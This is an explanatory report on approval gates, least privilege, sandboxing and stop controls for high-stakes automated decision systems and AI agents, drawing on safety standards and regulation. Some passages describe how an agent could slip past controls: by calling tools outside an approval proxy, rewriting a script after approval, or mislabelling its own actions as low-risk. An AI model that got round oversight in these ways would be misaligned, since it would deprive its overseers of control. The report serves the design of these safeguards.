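# Human approval, least privilege and sandboxing for automated decision systems in high-stakes software

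## What these controls are and where they come from

An automated decision system is software that selects an action or a ruling and either carries it out or proposes it to a person. Some of these systems act on equipment or data, such as a controller that changes a chemical dose or a script that alters a live database. Others make decisions about people and their money, such as releasing payments, flagging suspected fraud or scoring applications for benefits. The stakes are high when a mistake can injure someone, lose a great deal of money or permanently destroy records. Owners keep such software under human control mainly by requiring approval before it acts, limiting its access rights, isolating it from the live system, releasing it in stages and providing ways to stop it.

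An automated decision system need not contain any artificial intelligence. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department's system qualifies if it assists or replaces human judgment, so a fixed set of rules can qualify as easily as a neural network. A program that only checks an age limit written into the regulations does not qualify. The newest automated decision systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as a database, a browser or a command line. A conventional controller picks from a short list of actions that its designers foresaw, whereas an agent with a command line can do nearly anything the command line permits.

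### Advice, approval and supervision

Such software can involve a person in several ways. It may only advise, displaying a recommended dose that an operator who agrees then sets by hand. It may act after approval, in which case it sends the dose itself, but the change takes effect only once an operator authorises it. Or it may act under supervision, so that the change takes effect at once while an operator watches and can intervene. Engineers call advice and approval "human in the loop" because no action can take effect until a person authorises it. They call supervision "human on the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "human out of the loop", for systems designed to run without human input, and "human in command", where people decide how the system works in general and leave individual actions to it.

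Software that only advises has no connection to the pump, so its errors reach the water only if a person acts on them. Once the software can send the dose itself, something has to block its commands to the pump. Under supervision, nothing blocks them, and stopping an error depends on the operator noticing it and acting in time.

Laws differ in how much of this range they cover. Canada's directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, which requires an inventory of the state's high-risk systems, also covers software that serves to "assist or replace" human discretion. California's newer privacy regulations are narrower. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a briefing by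 the law firm Akin Gump. Software that advises a person who makes the actual decision would fall under the Government Code and probably outside the privacy regulations.

### An invented example

The plant in this example and its figures are invented. Software at a water-treatment plant sets the chlorine dose every hour, or 8,760 times a year. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink. About ten of the software's proposed doses a year would be harmful if they took effect. A bad dose causes harm 60 minutes after it starts. The tolerable rate of harm is 0.01 a year, or once in a hundred years.

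Without safeguards, the plant would harm its customers ten times a year, so the safeguards together have to cut the rate by a factor of 1,000. Only one proposal in 876 is harmful, so an operator who reviews every proposal would see a harmful one about every five weeks. The software makes its next hourly decision just as the harm begins, so it cannot be counted on to correct its own mistake.

The tolerable rate is chosen rather than measured, and someone has to be accountable for that choice. In an overview of its safety work, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical technology, ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society" (IEC, 2022).

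### The controls in outline

An approval gate holds a proposed action until an authorised person other than the proposer allows or refuses it. The enforcement point is the component that lets the action through or blocks it, and it must be outside the software's control. If the dosing software could write "approved" into the record, it could proceed without the operator's consent.

Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access that its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The dosing software has to read the chlorine sensors and propose a dose, but it doesn't need to change the alarm limits or the list of people who may approve. Unlike human approval, this control works whether or not anybody is paying attention.

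Isolation confines software to an environment, called a sandbox, where it cannot affect anything outside. In a sandbox, the dosing software could calculate doses from copied sensor readings without moving a pump. Software in a perfect sandbox can't do any useful work outside it either, so a system that has to act on the outside world needs some way out, and the other controls have to guard that opening.

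(AI law uses the same word for something different. A "regulatory sandbox" is a trial scheme in which a regulator supervises a company while the company develops or tests a new system. Software in such a scheme may be dealing with real users, and nothing about the scheme confines it technically.)

Staged release widens the software's reach in steps, for example from recorded data to one pump and then to the whole plant. The key step is the move into production, the live system where the software works with real data, money, equipment or people. The Government of Canada defines production by its consequences, so a small pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but a trial in a laboratory or sandbox does not.

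Stopping covers emergency stops, manual overrides and automatic limits that work without a person. A stop is useful only if it happens before the harm and improves the situation. Switching off the chlorine pump at the water plant would not meet the second condition, because untreated water would keep flowing to customers.

### Hazards, safe states and independence

Safety engineers separate a dangerous condition from the harm that may follow. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as the resulting injury, damage or loss. Risk combines how severe the mishap would be with how probable it is. At the water plant, the hazard is a bad dose in the pipes and the mishap is people falling ill. A safeguard can still prevent the illness during the 60 minutes between the two.

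A safe state is a condition, defined in advance, in which the hazard is absent or contained. NASA's *SWE-134*, which covers the design of safety-critical software, gives "disarmed", "power off" and "standby" as examples, and requires projects to start, restart and shut down their software in a known safe state. Many machines are safe when they are off, but the water plant is not, so its engineers would have to define a different safe state, perhaps a fixed dose that suits most conditions.

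IEC (2004), a basic guide to the IEC's safety standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake, and the blade stops within a second. This protects a cleaner's hand even if the cleaner has forgotten that the machine is running. An independent protection layer is based on the same idea and is a safeguard that works regardless of the original fault and of whether other safeguards have failed.

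Safeguards can easily lose their independence. Suppose a broken chlorine sensor reads low. The dosing software proposes too much chlorine, and the operator, who sees the same low reading, approves it. One fault has defeated both the software's own checks and the operator's judgment. The IEC lists such common-cause failures among the sources of danger, along with software errors and human error. It also counts the critical actions of a human operator as part of the safety system, along with the sensors and valves. On that view, an approver is a component with a failure rate, which the designer needs to know at least roughly.

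The Department of Defense standard goes further and ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out ranks highest, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. The standard discourages relying on procedures and training alone where the result could be catastrophic or critical. An approval gate does not fit neatly into one level, because the lock is an engineered device but the reviewer's judgment depends on procedure and training. A chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous overdose would prevent overdoses more reliably than any reviewer, but it would not prevent a dose that is too low.

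Assurance is the grounds for believing that these controls work. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the strength of a safeguard from how much confidence in it is justified. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The level of rigour is the amount of analysis and testing a standard requires, and it rises with the harm the software could cause. Much of this work has to happen before the system goes live. A study of 34 control-system incidents, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and reproduced in part by IEC, traced 44% of them mainly to the specification and more than 60% to faults already present when the system entered service. The sample is small, but the result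 makes sense, because a gate specified to check the wrong thing will keep checking it even if the gate is built correctly.

### The security principles of 1975

The thinking on access and isolation goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder written for the era of shared mainframes. It reports that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, the paper offers eight design principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them bear directly on automated decision systems.

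Least privilege, the best known of these controls, means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more secure than a lock needing one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder give bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. An approval gate applies the same principle, with the software holding one key and the operator the other. NASA has a related requirement that an operator take at least two independent actions to override a software function. Because one person can take both actions, this requirement protects against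 accidental overrides but not against bad judgment.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. At the water plant, a maintenance connection that bypasses the approval gate would break this principle, even if the gate worked well for everyone else.

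Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone who lacks a permission they need cannot do their work and complains. If the system instead allowed everything not on a list of prohibitions, a gap in the list would let through an action that should be forbidden, and the mistake might never be noticed. Refusal is not always safe when the system controls machinery, however. When the gate refuses a new chlorine dose at a water plant, the old dose keeps running, and it may be harmful if the incoming water has changed.

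The paper's glossary includes an early form of the approval gate. A "prescript" is a rule that a person must follow before getting access, meant to create an opportunity for someone to judge whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a design's violation of any of their principles as a sign of possible trouble that should be investigated, not as a breach of an absolute rule.

### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

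A binding rule is a law, or an order within an organisation, that the people under it must follow. A contractual standard binds a supplier because a customer has written it into the contract. Guidance binds nobody, though a regulator may still measure a company against it. One document can be all of these at once for different readers, so "the standard requires" means little unless the reader knows whom it applies to.

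The parent safety standard is IEC 61508, which covers safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment. Its second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced the first edition of 1998. Committees have adapted it for individual sectors, as IEC 61511 for the process industry, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants. EE World Online's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511 and ISO 26262* also lists ISO 26262 for cars, EN 50128 for railways and IEC 62304 for medical devices. Companies can adopt IEC 61508 voluntarily, but IEC notes that safety regulators use international standards as the basis for what is reasonable, so a firm that ignored the standard would have to explain why after an accident.

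MIL-STD-882E is the clearest example of a contractual standard. It binds a supplier when a solicitation or contract requires it, and if the contract specifies no tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version of 27 September 2023 as active. NASA, by contrast, imposes its software requirements on its own project managers.

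NIST's catalogue, usually cited as SP 800-53, is legally binding on US federal agencies outside national security and voluntary for everyone else, according to MSSP Alert's *NIST Widens Security, Privacy Framework Beyond Federal Government*. NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August, mainly to address software updates and patches. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. Auditors certify organisations against it, and customers often ask for the certificate.

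Safety and security developed as separate fields. IEC's guide to the first edition of IEC 61508 leaves precautions against unauthorised people outside the standard, so an engineer who followed that edition alone could have built an otherwise excellent chlorine cut-off that an intruder could disable.

Financial regulators write binding rules for their field. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, requires brokers with access to an exchange to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. AI laws are the most recent. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in their report on a research seminar about such oversight. Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds most federal departments, and Californian businesses that already use automated decision-making technology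 for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the state's privacy regulations.

Security guidance for AI agents is unfinished. NIST is adapting its catalogue to them in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October 2026. NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, and both were still in development that month. Until they are finished, a federal agency that deploys an agent has to work from the general catalogue.

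## Deciding which actions need a person

Nobody can review everything that busy software does. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many requests approve them by reflex. An organisation must therefore choose which actions need a person. Safety engineers, legislators and designers of AI agents use different tests for this. Some of these tests also relax other duties when a person is involved, which can tempt a designer to add a person who does very little.

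### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, grades software to set how much analysis and testing it needs. Software that can act alone often gets a stricter grade than software that cannot, though the standard doesn't list actions that require a person. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describes four steps. Engineers start with a hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, combine that with the severity of the possible accident to find the required work, and check whether the developers did it. Each function is graded separately, so a water plant's dosing function would get a different grade from its monthly reports.

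The tables below follow the standard's 2012 text. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that Change 1, a September 2023 amendment, added the protection of civilians to the standard's aims. DeLuca and Vega describe no change to the software tables.

When the Department of Defense assesses the risk of software, it uses the software's degree of control in place of the probability of an accident. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but most software is written for one application and has no such record.

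Severity has four levels. An accident that could kill even one person is catastrophic, however unlikely the death. So is one that could totally and permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. An accident is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents include injuries that make someone miss a day's work and losses of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible.

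The degree of control has five categories:

- **Autonomous (1):** The software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else has a planned way to detect a fault and step in before the accident.
- **Semi-autonomous (2):** The software acts by itself but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
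- **Redundant fault tolerant (3):** The software issues commands that something else must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has several such mechanisms behind it.
- **Influential (4):** The software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
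- **No safety impact (5):** The software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies information that matters to safety.

Severity and control together give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
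| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the level of rigour. A lower number means more work:

| Index | What developers must analyse | Testing | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety | Serious |
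| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Specific to safety | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None specific to safety | None |

The control category affects the index most when the severity of the worst accident is in the middle of the range. Moving from category 1 to category 3 changes the index from 1 to 3 if the worst accident is critical, but doesn't change it if the worst accident is negligible.

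A programme can go ahead without the required work only if someone accepts the risk. If index 1 tasks are incomplete, the programme manager must decide whether to pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate authority can accept a high risk. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Under the standard, people therefore decide whether to accept the system's risk, not whether a particular action should go ahead.

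### Grading the water plant twice

At the invented water plant, a bad chlorine dose causes harm after 60 minutes. Contaminated water can kill, so the severity is catastrophic.

Suppose first that the software acts alone. If nothing else could detect a bad dose and correct it in time, the software is in category 1. If the plant added an independent chlorine monitor that switched to a safe fallback dose within the hour, the software would move to category 2. Its index is 1 in both cases, so the developers have to analyse everything down to the code. (For a neural network, reading the code would reveal little, because the behaviour depends on numbers learned in training.)

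Now suppose the software can only propose a dose and an operator must complete the command. If the arrangement qualifies for category 3, the index rises to 2, and the developers no longer have to analyse the code but must still do the rest of the work. If a bad dose could put people in hospital but not kill anyone, severity would be critical, the index would go from 1 to 3, and the developers could skip the design analysis as well.

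The plant may not qualify for Category 3, which requires redundant sources of safety information as well as a second party. An operator who sees only the reading from the software's own chlorine sensor doesn't provide that redundancy.

Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposes a stricter check. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Smith assumes that the software always fails, that an operator fails once in 1,000 times and that a hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000, then calculates the probability of the accident. If the accident is certain, the software is in category 1. A probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million suggests category 2, and a smaller one suggests category 3.

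With those figures, if an operator is the plant's only safeguard, the probability is 1 in 1,000. That puts the software in category 2 with an index of 1, so adding the operator would save the developers no work. Adding one hardware safeguard lowers the probability to 1 in 10 million, which is still category 2. Adding a second lowers it to 1 in 100 billion, which moves the software to category 3. Smith offers these ranges only as a rule of thumb, and multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. It is also uncertain whether an operator fails only once in 1,000 times.

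*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) gives a reading that is easier to satisfy. It puts software in category 3 if the software cannot start an action without the agreement of an independent outside actor. This rule is aimed at software that acts without agreement, and that failure has not happened if a careless operator approves a harmful dose. Elsewhere the paper defines independence strictly, requiring separate data, separate decisions and separate causes of failure, so an operator who relied on the software's sensor should not count. But the test does not measure how well the outside actor judges.

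### The second party can be a machine

The standard calls the party that completes the command a "control entity", but does not include the term in its list of definitions. Tran and colleagues say that the outside actor in category 2 and the independent controllers in category 3 can be hardware, software or human. A category 3 grade therefore does not show that a person approves anything. At the water plant, for example, a separate controller with its own chlorine sensor could refuse any dose outside fixed limits. It might well be a better check than a tired operator, at least for errors that fixed limits can catch.

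Where the second party is a person, the matrix gives engineers an awkward incentive to add an approval step whether or not it catches errors. Smith advises engineers who want a less demanding category to consider adding hardware controls or "operator verification", and notes that the change may save the cost of complex tasks such as code analysis. This is sensible if the operator catches errors, since less then depends on the code. But the matrix does not distinguish an operator who studies each proposed dose from one who presses the same key 8,760 times a year. On a lenient reading, adding a nominal approval step would lower a plant's recorded risk from high to serious even if the plant had done none of the required work.

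The Department of Defense provides a partial remedy in a non-mandatory appendix. It covers software defects that could remove protection against a catastrophic or critical accident, and rates them by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. On this scale, a dosing error that only the operator could stop would count as serious, however well the gate had scored in the matrix. But the scale treats a human action as equal to an interlock. A more cautious assessor would grade the software as though the operator always approved, and relax the grade only on evidence that the operator catches errors.

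### Canada's impact levels

Rules for decisions about people tend to state more directly when a person must decide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before a system goes into production, apply the requirements for the resulting impact level and publish the results. They must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

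The directive has four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are reversible and brief. Level II covers moderate impacts that are probably reversible and short-term. Level III covers high impacts that are difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV covers very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

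The level comes from a questionnaire about the people affected, the business process, the data and the system's design. Two of its scoring rules can work against caution. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes the system look safer. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points for safeguards also gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. Each level covers a quarter of the scale, so the deduction would move a system that scores 55% from Level III to Level II, where no person has to decide. In this case the safeguards, even if they are good, replace the human decision instead of supporting it.

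Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers partial automation, so a department can't avoid the Algorithmic Impact Assessment by having a person approve the results.

### Solely automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

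The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The military matrix sets no such minimum standard for the person involved.

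In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had refused asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would not disclose the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor.

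The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the agency could have denied making a decision and the lender, which made one, would not have known how the score worked.

The ruling matters for approval gates because the court considered what determined the outcome, not just who took the final step. If a bank's staff confirm nearly every fraud alert, a court might treat the alert itself as the decision. That would extend the ruling, however, since the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the review is a formality, because reviewers will often agree with software that is usually right.

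### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. Dosing software at a European water plant could fall into the last group if it used AI and counted as a safety component. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

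Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

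The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

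These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Both dates are fixed, regardless of when the supporting technical standards are ready.

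A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities will use are treated separately. If a company sold a recruitment tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged, Article 14 would not apply to it.

Summaries of the new timetable differ on industrial machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes machinery under the August 2028 date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that machinery has moved out of the full high-risk regime, and that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules. Manufacturers of AI-controlled machines will therefore have to follow those rules as well as the AI Act's calendar.

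### Tests for AI agents

Engineers can classify a conventional controller's functions by risk before it goes live, but the approval gate for an AI agent with a command line has to classify each action as it arises. Huang and Zhou describe a three-stage design. Rules first block forbidden actions, even if another rule would allow them. Other rules then allow low-risk actions, and a person reviews the rest. An unfamiliar action therefore waits for approval, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require.

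Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Reading a file does no damage and leaves nothing to undo, at least if its contents stay where they are. Deleting the only copy of a company's accounts is irreversible and very damaging. The method depends on accurate labels, and it would be unwise to let the agent supply them, because an agent that misunderstands an action will probably mislabel it too. Huang and Zhou tested whether their broader framework could describe systems in four fields, including lending and healthcare, which does not show whether the approval gate prevents harm.

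Reversibility is hard to judge because an action may be reversible only for a limited time. An operator at the water plant can restore the old chlorine setting in seconds, but nobody can recall water that customers have already drunk, so in practice the dose is reversible for only 60 minutes. Deleting a file is reversible for as long as a usable backup exists. A designer therefore has to know how quickly somebody would notice the mistake, as well as whether an undo command exists. The test can also be too broad if applied literally. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, but requiring approval for every routine reply would soon produce the approval fatigue that the gate was meant to avoid.

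A test based on size alone avoids that problem, but it requires someone to predict the damage and can miss damage that accumulates. Huang and Zhou point out that actions may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and they recommend containment for such cases, including limits on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend.

Neither test depends on who is harmed, so a designer may also want to check whether an action affects anyone outside the organisation. A company can reverse a mistaken transfer between its own accounts, but to recover money from a stranger it needs the stranger's cooperation or a court. Outsiders also had no say in the decision to use the agent, and they may not know that it caused their problem. The older rules already reflect this concern. Canada's directive covers decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and the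 2023 amendment to the military standard added harm to civilians. But the outsider test alone is too broad for a business whose agent deals with customers all day.

### When an action is small, frequent and irreversible

The tests' results differ most clearly for small actions that software repeats many times and cannot undo. Suppose a retailer's AI agent permanently deletes 2,000 customer records a day as duplicates, and one in 1,000 is not a duplicate. Each wrong deletion costs $50 to repair and causes the customer some trouble.

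Under the reversibility test, every deletion should wait for a person's approval. The outsider test gives the same result because the records concern customers. But the expected damage is only $100 a day, from two wrong deletions, so a test based on size would let the agent continue. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply, because losing a shop record that looks like a duplicate rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect. Canada's level descriptions would offer little help even to a federal department, because they pair small effects with reversible ones and large effects with irreversible ones, and the loss here is small but irreversible.

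Reviewing every deletion at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours a day, all to look for two mistakes. It is doubtful that people stay attentive when errors are this rare, and experiments on human reviewers are directly relevant to this question.

The estimate of $100 a day also assumes the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a software update changes how the database stores surnames, and the agent starts treating every record it processes as a duplicate. It would then do $100,000 of damage in a day and $1 million in ten days. By the cost thresholds in MIL-STD-882E, the accident would go from negligible to marginal after one day and to critical after ten. For software that acts alone, the index would change from 4 to 3 and then to 1. The grade depends on whether the assessor counts a single deletion or everything the agent could delete before somebody noticed, and the second is better for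 a system that can repeat its mistakes.

This suggests asking a person to approve each day's batch instead of each record. The agent could submit its 2,000 proposed deletions, and a reviewer could check a random sample of 100 in about 50 minutes. On an ordinary day with two mistakes, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including either one. If 5% of the batch were wrong, the chance of including at least one mistake would be more than 99%. Assuming the reviewer recognises wrong deletions, sampling would usually miss isolated errors but would be very likely to catch the systematic failure that could cost $1 million.

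The retailer can handle the isolated errors by making the action reversible. The agent could hide the records for 30 days before deleting them, so that staff could restore a record if a customer complained. The delay would not help a customer who signs in once a year, and it would not suit records that the retailer must legally erase promptly. Records with an unpaid refund or an open dispute should still wait for individual approval, because a mistake there could cost the customer far more than $50.

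## How an approval gate works

When an organisation has decided that an action needs a person's approval, an approval gate holds the action until that person answers. The gate works in several steps, and a fault in any of them can let a harmful action through. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the dosing software at the invented water plant proposes raising the chlorine dose at one pump from 2.0 to 2.6 milligrams per litre.

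### One request from start to finish

The software first sends the enforcement point a request that specifies the pump, the new dose and an expiry time. It cannot command the pump directly. If it could, the same fault that produced a bad dose might also make it skip the request.

The enforcement point holds the request and alerts an operator. The Amazon Web Services design guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one way to do this. The workflow issues a token that identifies the request, then pauses so that the change doesn't take effect before the operator reviews it. An approval application shows the operator the request and sends the token back with the answer. The application holds the credentials to restart the workflow, so operators don't restart it themselves.

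Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside services, and developers can place the approval gate on that connection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that forwards each call, blocks it or refers it to the user. Such a proxy can't stop actions that don't go through it. For example, an agent that also has a command line and the user's email password could delete messages without using the protocol.

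The operator then needs evidence, because without it they can check only whether 2.6 looks like a normal number. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the data behind it, the likely consequences and the agent's reasoning, with the main factors highlighted. The approval dialog in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, shows less. According to OpenClaw's documentation, *Exec approvals*, it displays the command and its arguments, the folder, the program's location, the agent's identity and some policy details. A programmer can see exactly what will run, but not why. The agent's reasoning would explain why, but if the agent is mistaken, its reasoning usually will be too. At the water plant, a reading from a second chlorine sensor would be more useful than a longer explanation from the dosing software.

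The gate must also check who is answering and whether that person may approve this action. Otherwise, anyone at an unlocked screen could approve the dose. Convenience features can weaken this check. For example, OpenClaw lets users forward approval prompts to a chat channel and approve them there, so an intruder who took over the chat account could approve commands too. According to OpenClaw, its approvals reduce the risk of accidents but do not separate one user's authority from another's. It treats anyone who has authenticated to the central program as a trusted operator.

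An approval has to apply to the exact action, including its arguments (the values the command will use). If the gate recorded only that the operator had approved "a dose change", the software could get approval for 2.6 and then send 26. Scripts are harder to control than numbers because an agent could rewrite a script after getting approval to run it. To prevent this, OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command, folder and environment settings and, where it can, to one script file. If that file changes before the command runs, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. The file check is only "best-effort", since a script may load other files that the gate does not track.

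The approval should work only once. If the network fails before the pump confirms the new dose, the gate may send the command again. Setting the dose to 2.6 twice does no harm, but raising it from 2.0 by 0.6 twice gives 3.2, and releasing a payment twice could lose the money. The gate therefore has to mark the approval as used and check whether the first command took effect before it retries.

Finally, the gate records each decision. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the alert and the answer. Comparing the two times would show whether an operator approves every dose within two seconds. Without these records, a plant could not tell after an accident whether the operator had approved the dose or the gate had failed. Neither the software nor the operator should be able to edit the records. An older wording of NIST's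 security catalogue, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, provides for two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

### When nobody answers

AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if its approval gate has no time limit and the reviewer is away. It recommends a deadline, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation. OpenClaw also treats silence as a denial. If silence counted as approval, every request made while the reviewer was away would go through, including bad ones.

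At the water plant, however, a refusal keeps the old dose in place, which can be more dangerous than approving the new one. If the software proposed 2.6 because dirtier water began entering the plant at 2 p.m., harm would begin at 3 p.m. unless the dose changed.

The approval deadline therefore has to depend on how soon the hazardous event could occur. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event. The plant might give its operator until 2:15 to respond and a supervisor until 2:30, which leaves half an hour for a predefined fallback dose to take effect. A 60-minute deadline would be too long, even if someone usually responded within five minutes.

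A designer could instead let some requests through when nobody answers, which is reasonable if the action can only make things safer, such as closing a valve on a leaking tank. Chlorine dosing is less simple because both too much and too little can hurt people. If unanswered dose requests took effect after 30 minutes, the software would act without approval whenever the operators were busiest, which may well be when it is most likely to be wrong.

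A gate can block a necessary action even when someone is present to take it. NIST includes an "audited override" in its catalogue (control AC-3(10)) for situations such as a threat to human life. The organisation decides in advance which roles may bypass an access control and under what conditions, and the system records each use. An override would let a shift supervisor change the dose if the approval application had crashed, but it would not help if nobody was in the control room.

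### NASA's rules for hazardous commands

Several design rules in SWE-134, part of NASA's software engineering requirements (NPR 7150.2D), apply directly when a command passes an approval gate.

Under one rule, no single software event or action may initiate a hazard the project has identified. A gate can break this rule even though it involves a person. If the chlorine pump changed its dose whenever it received a message marked "approved", one stray message could start an overdose. The pump's controller should instead require both a pending request and a matching approval, so neither has any effect alone.

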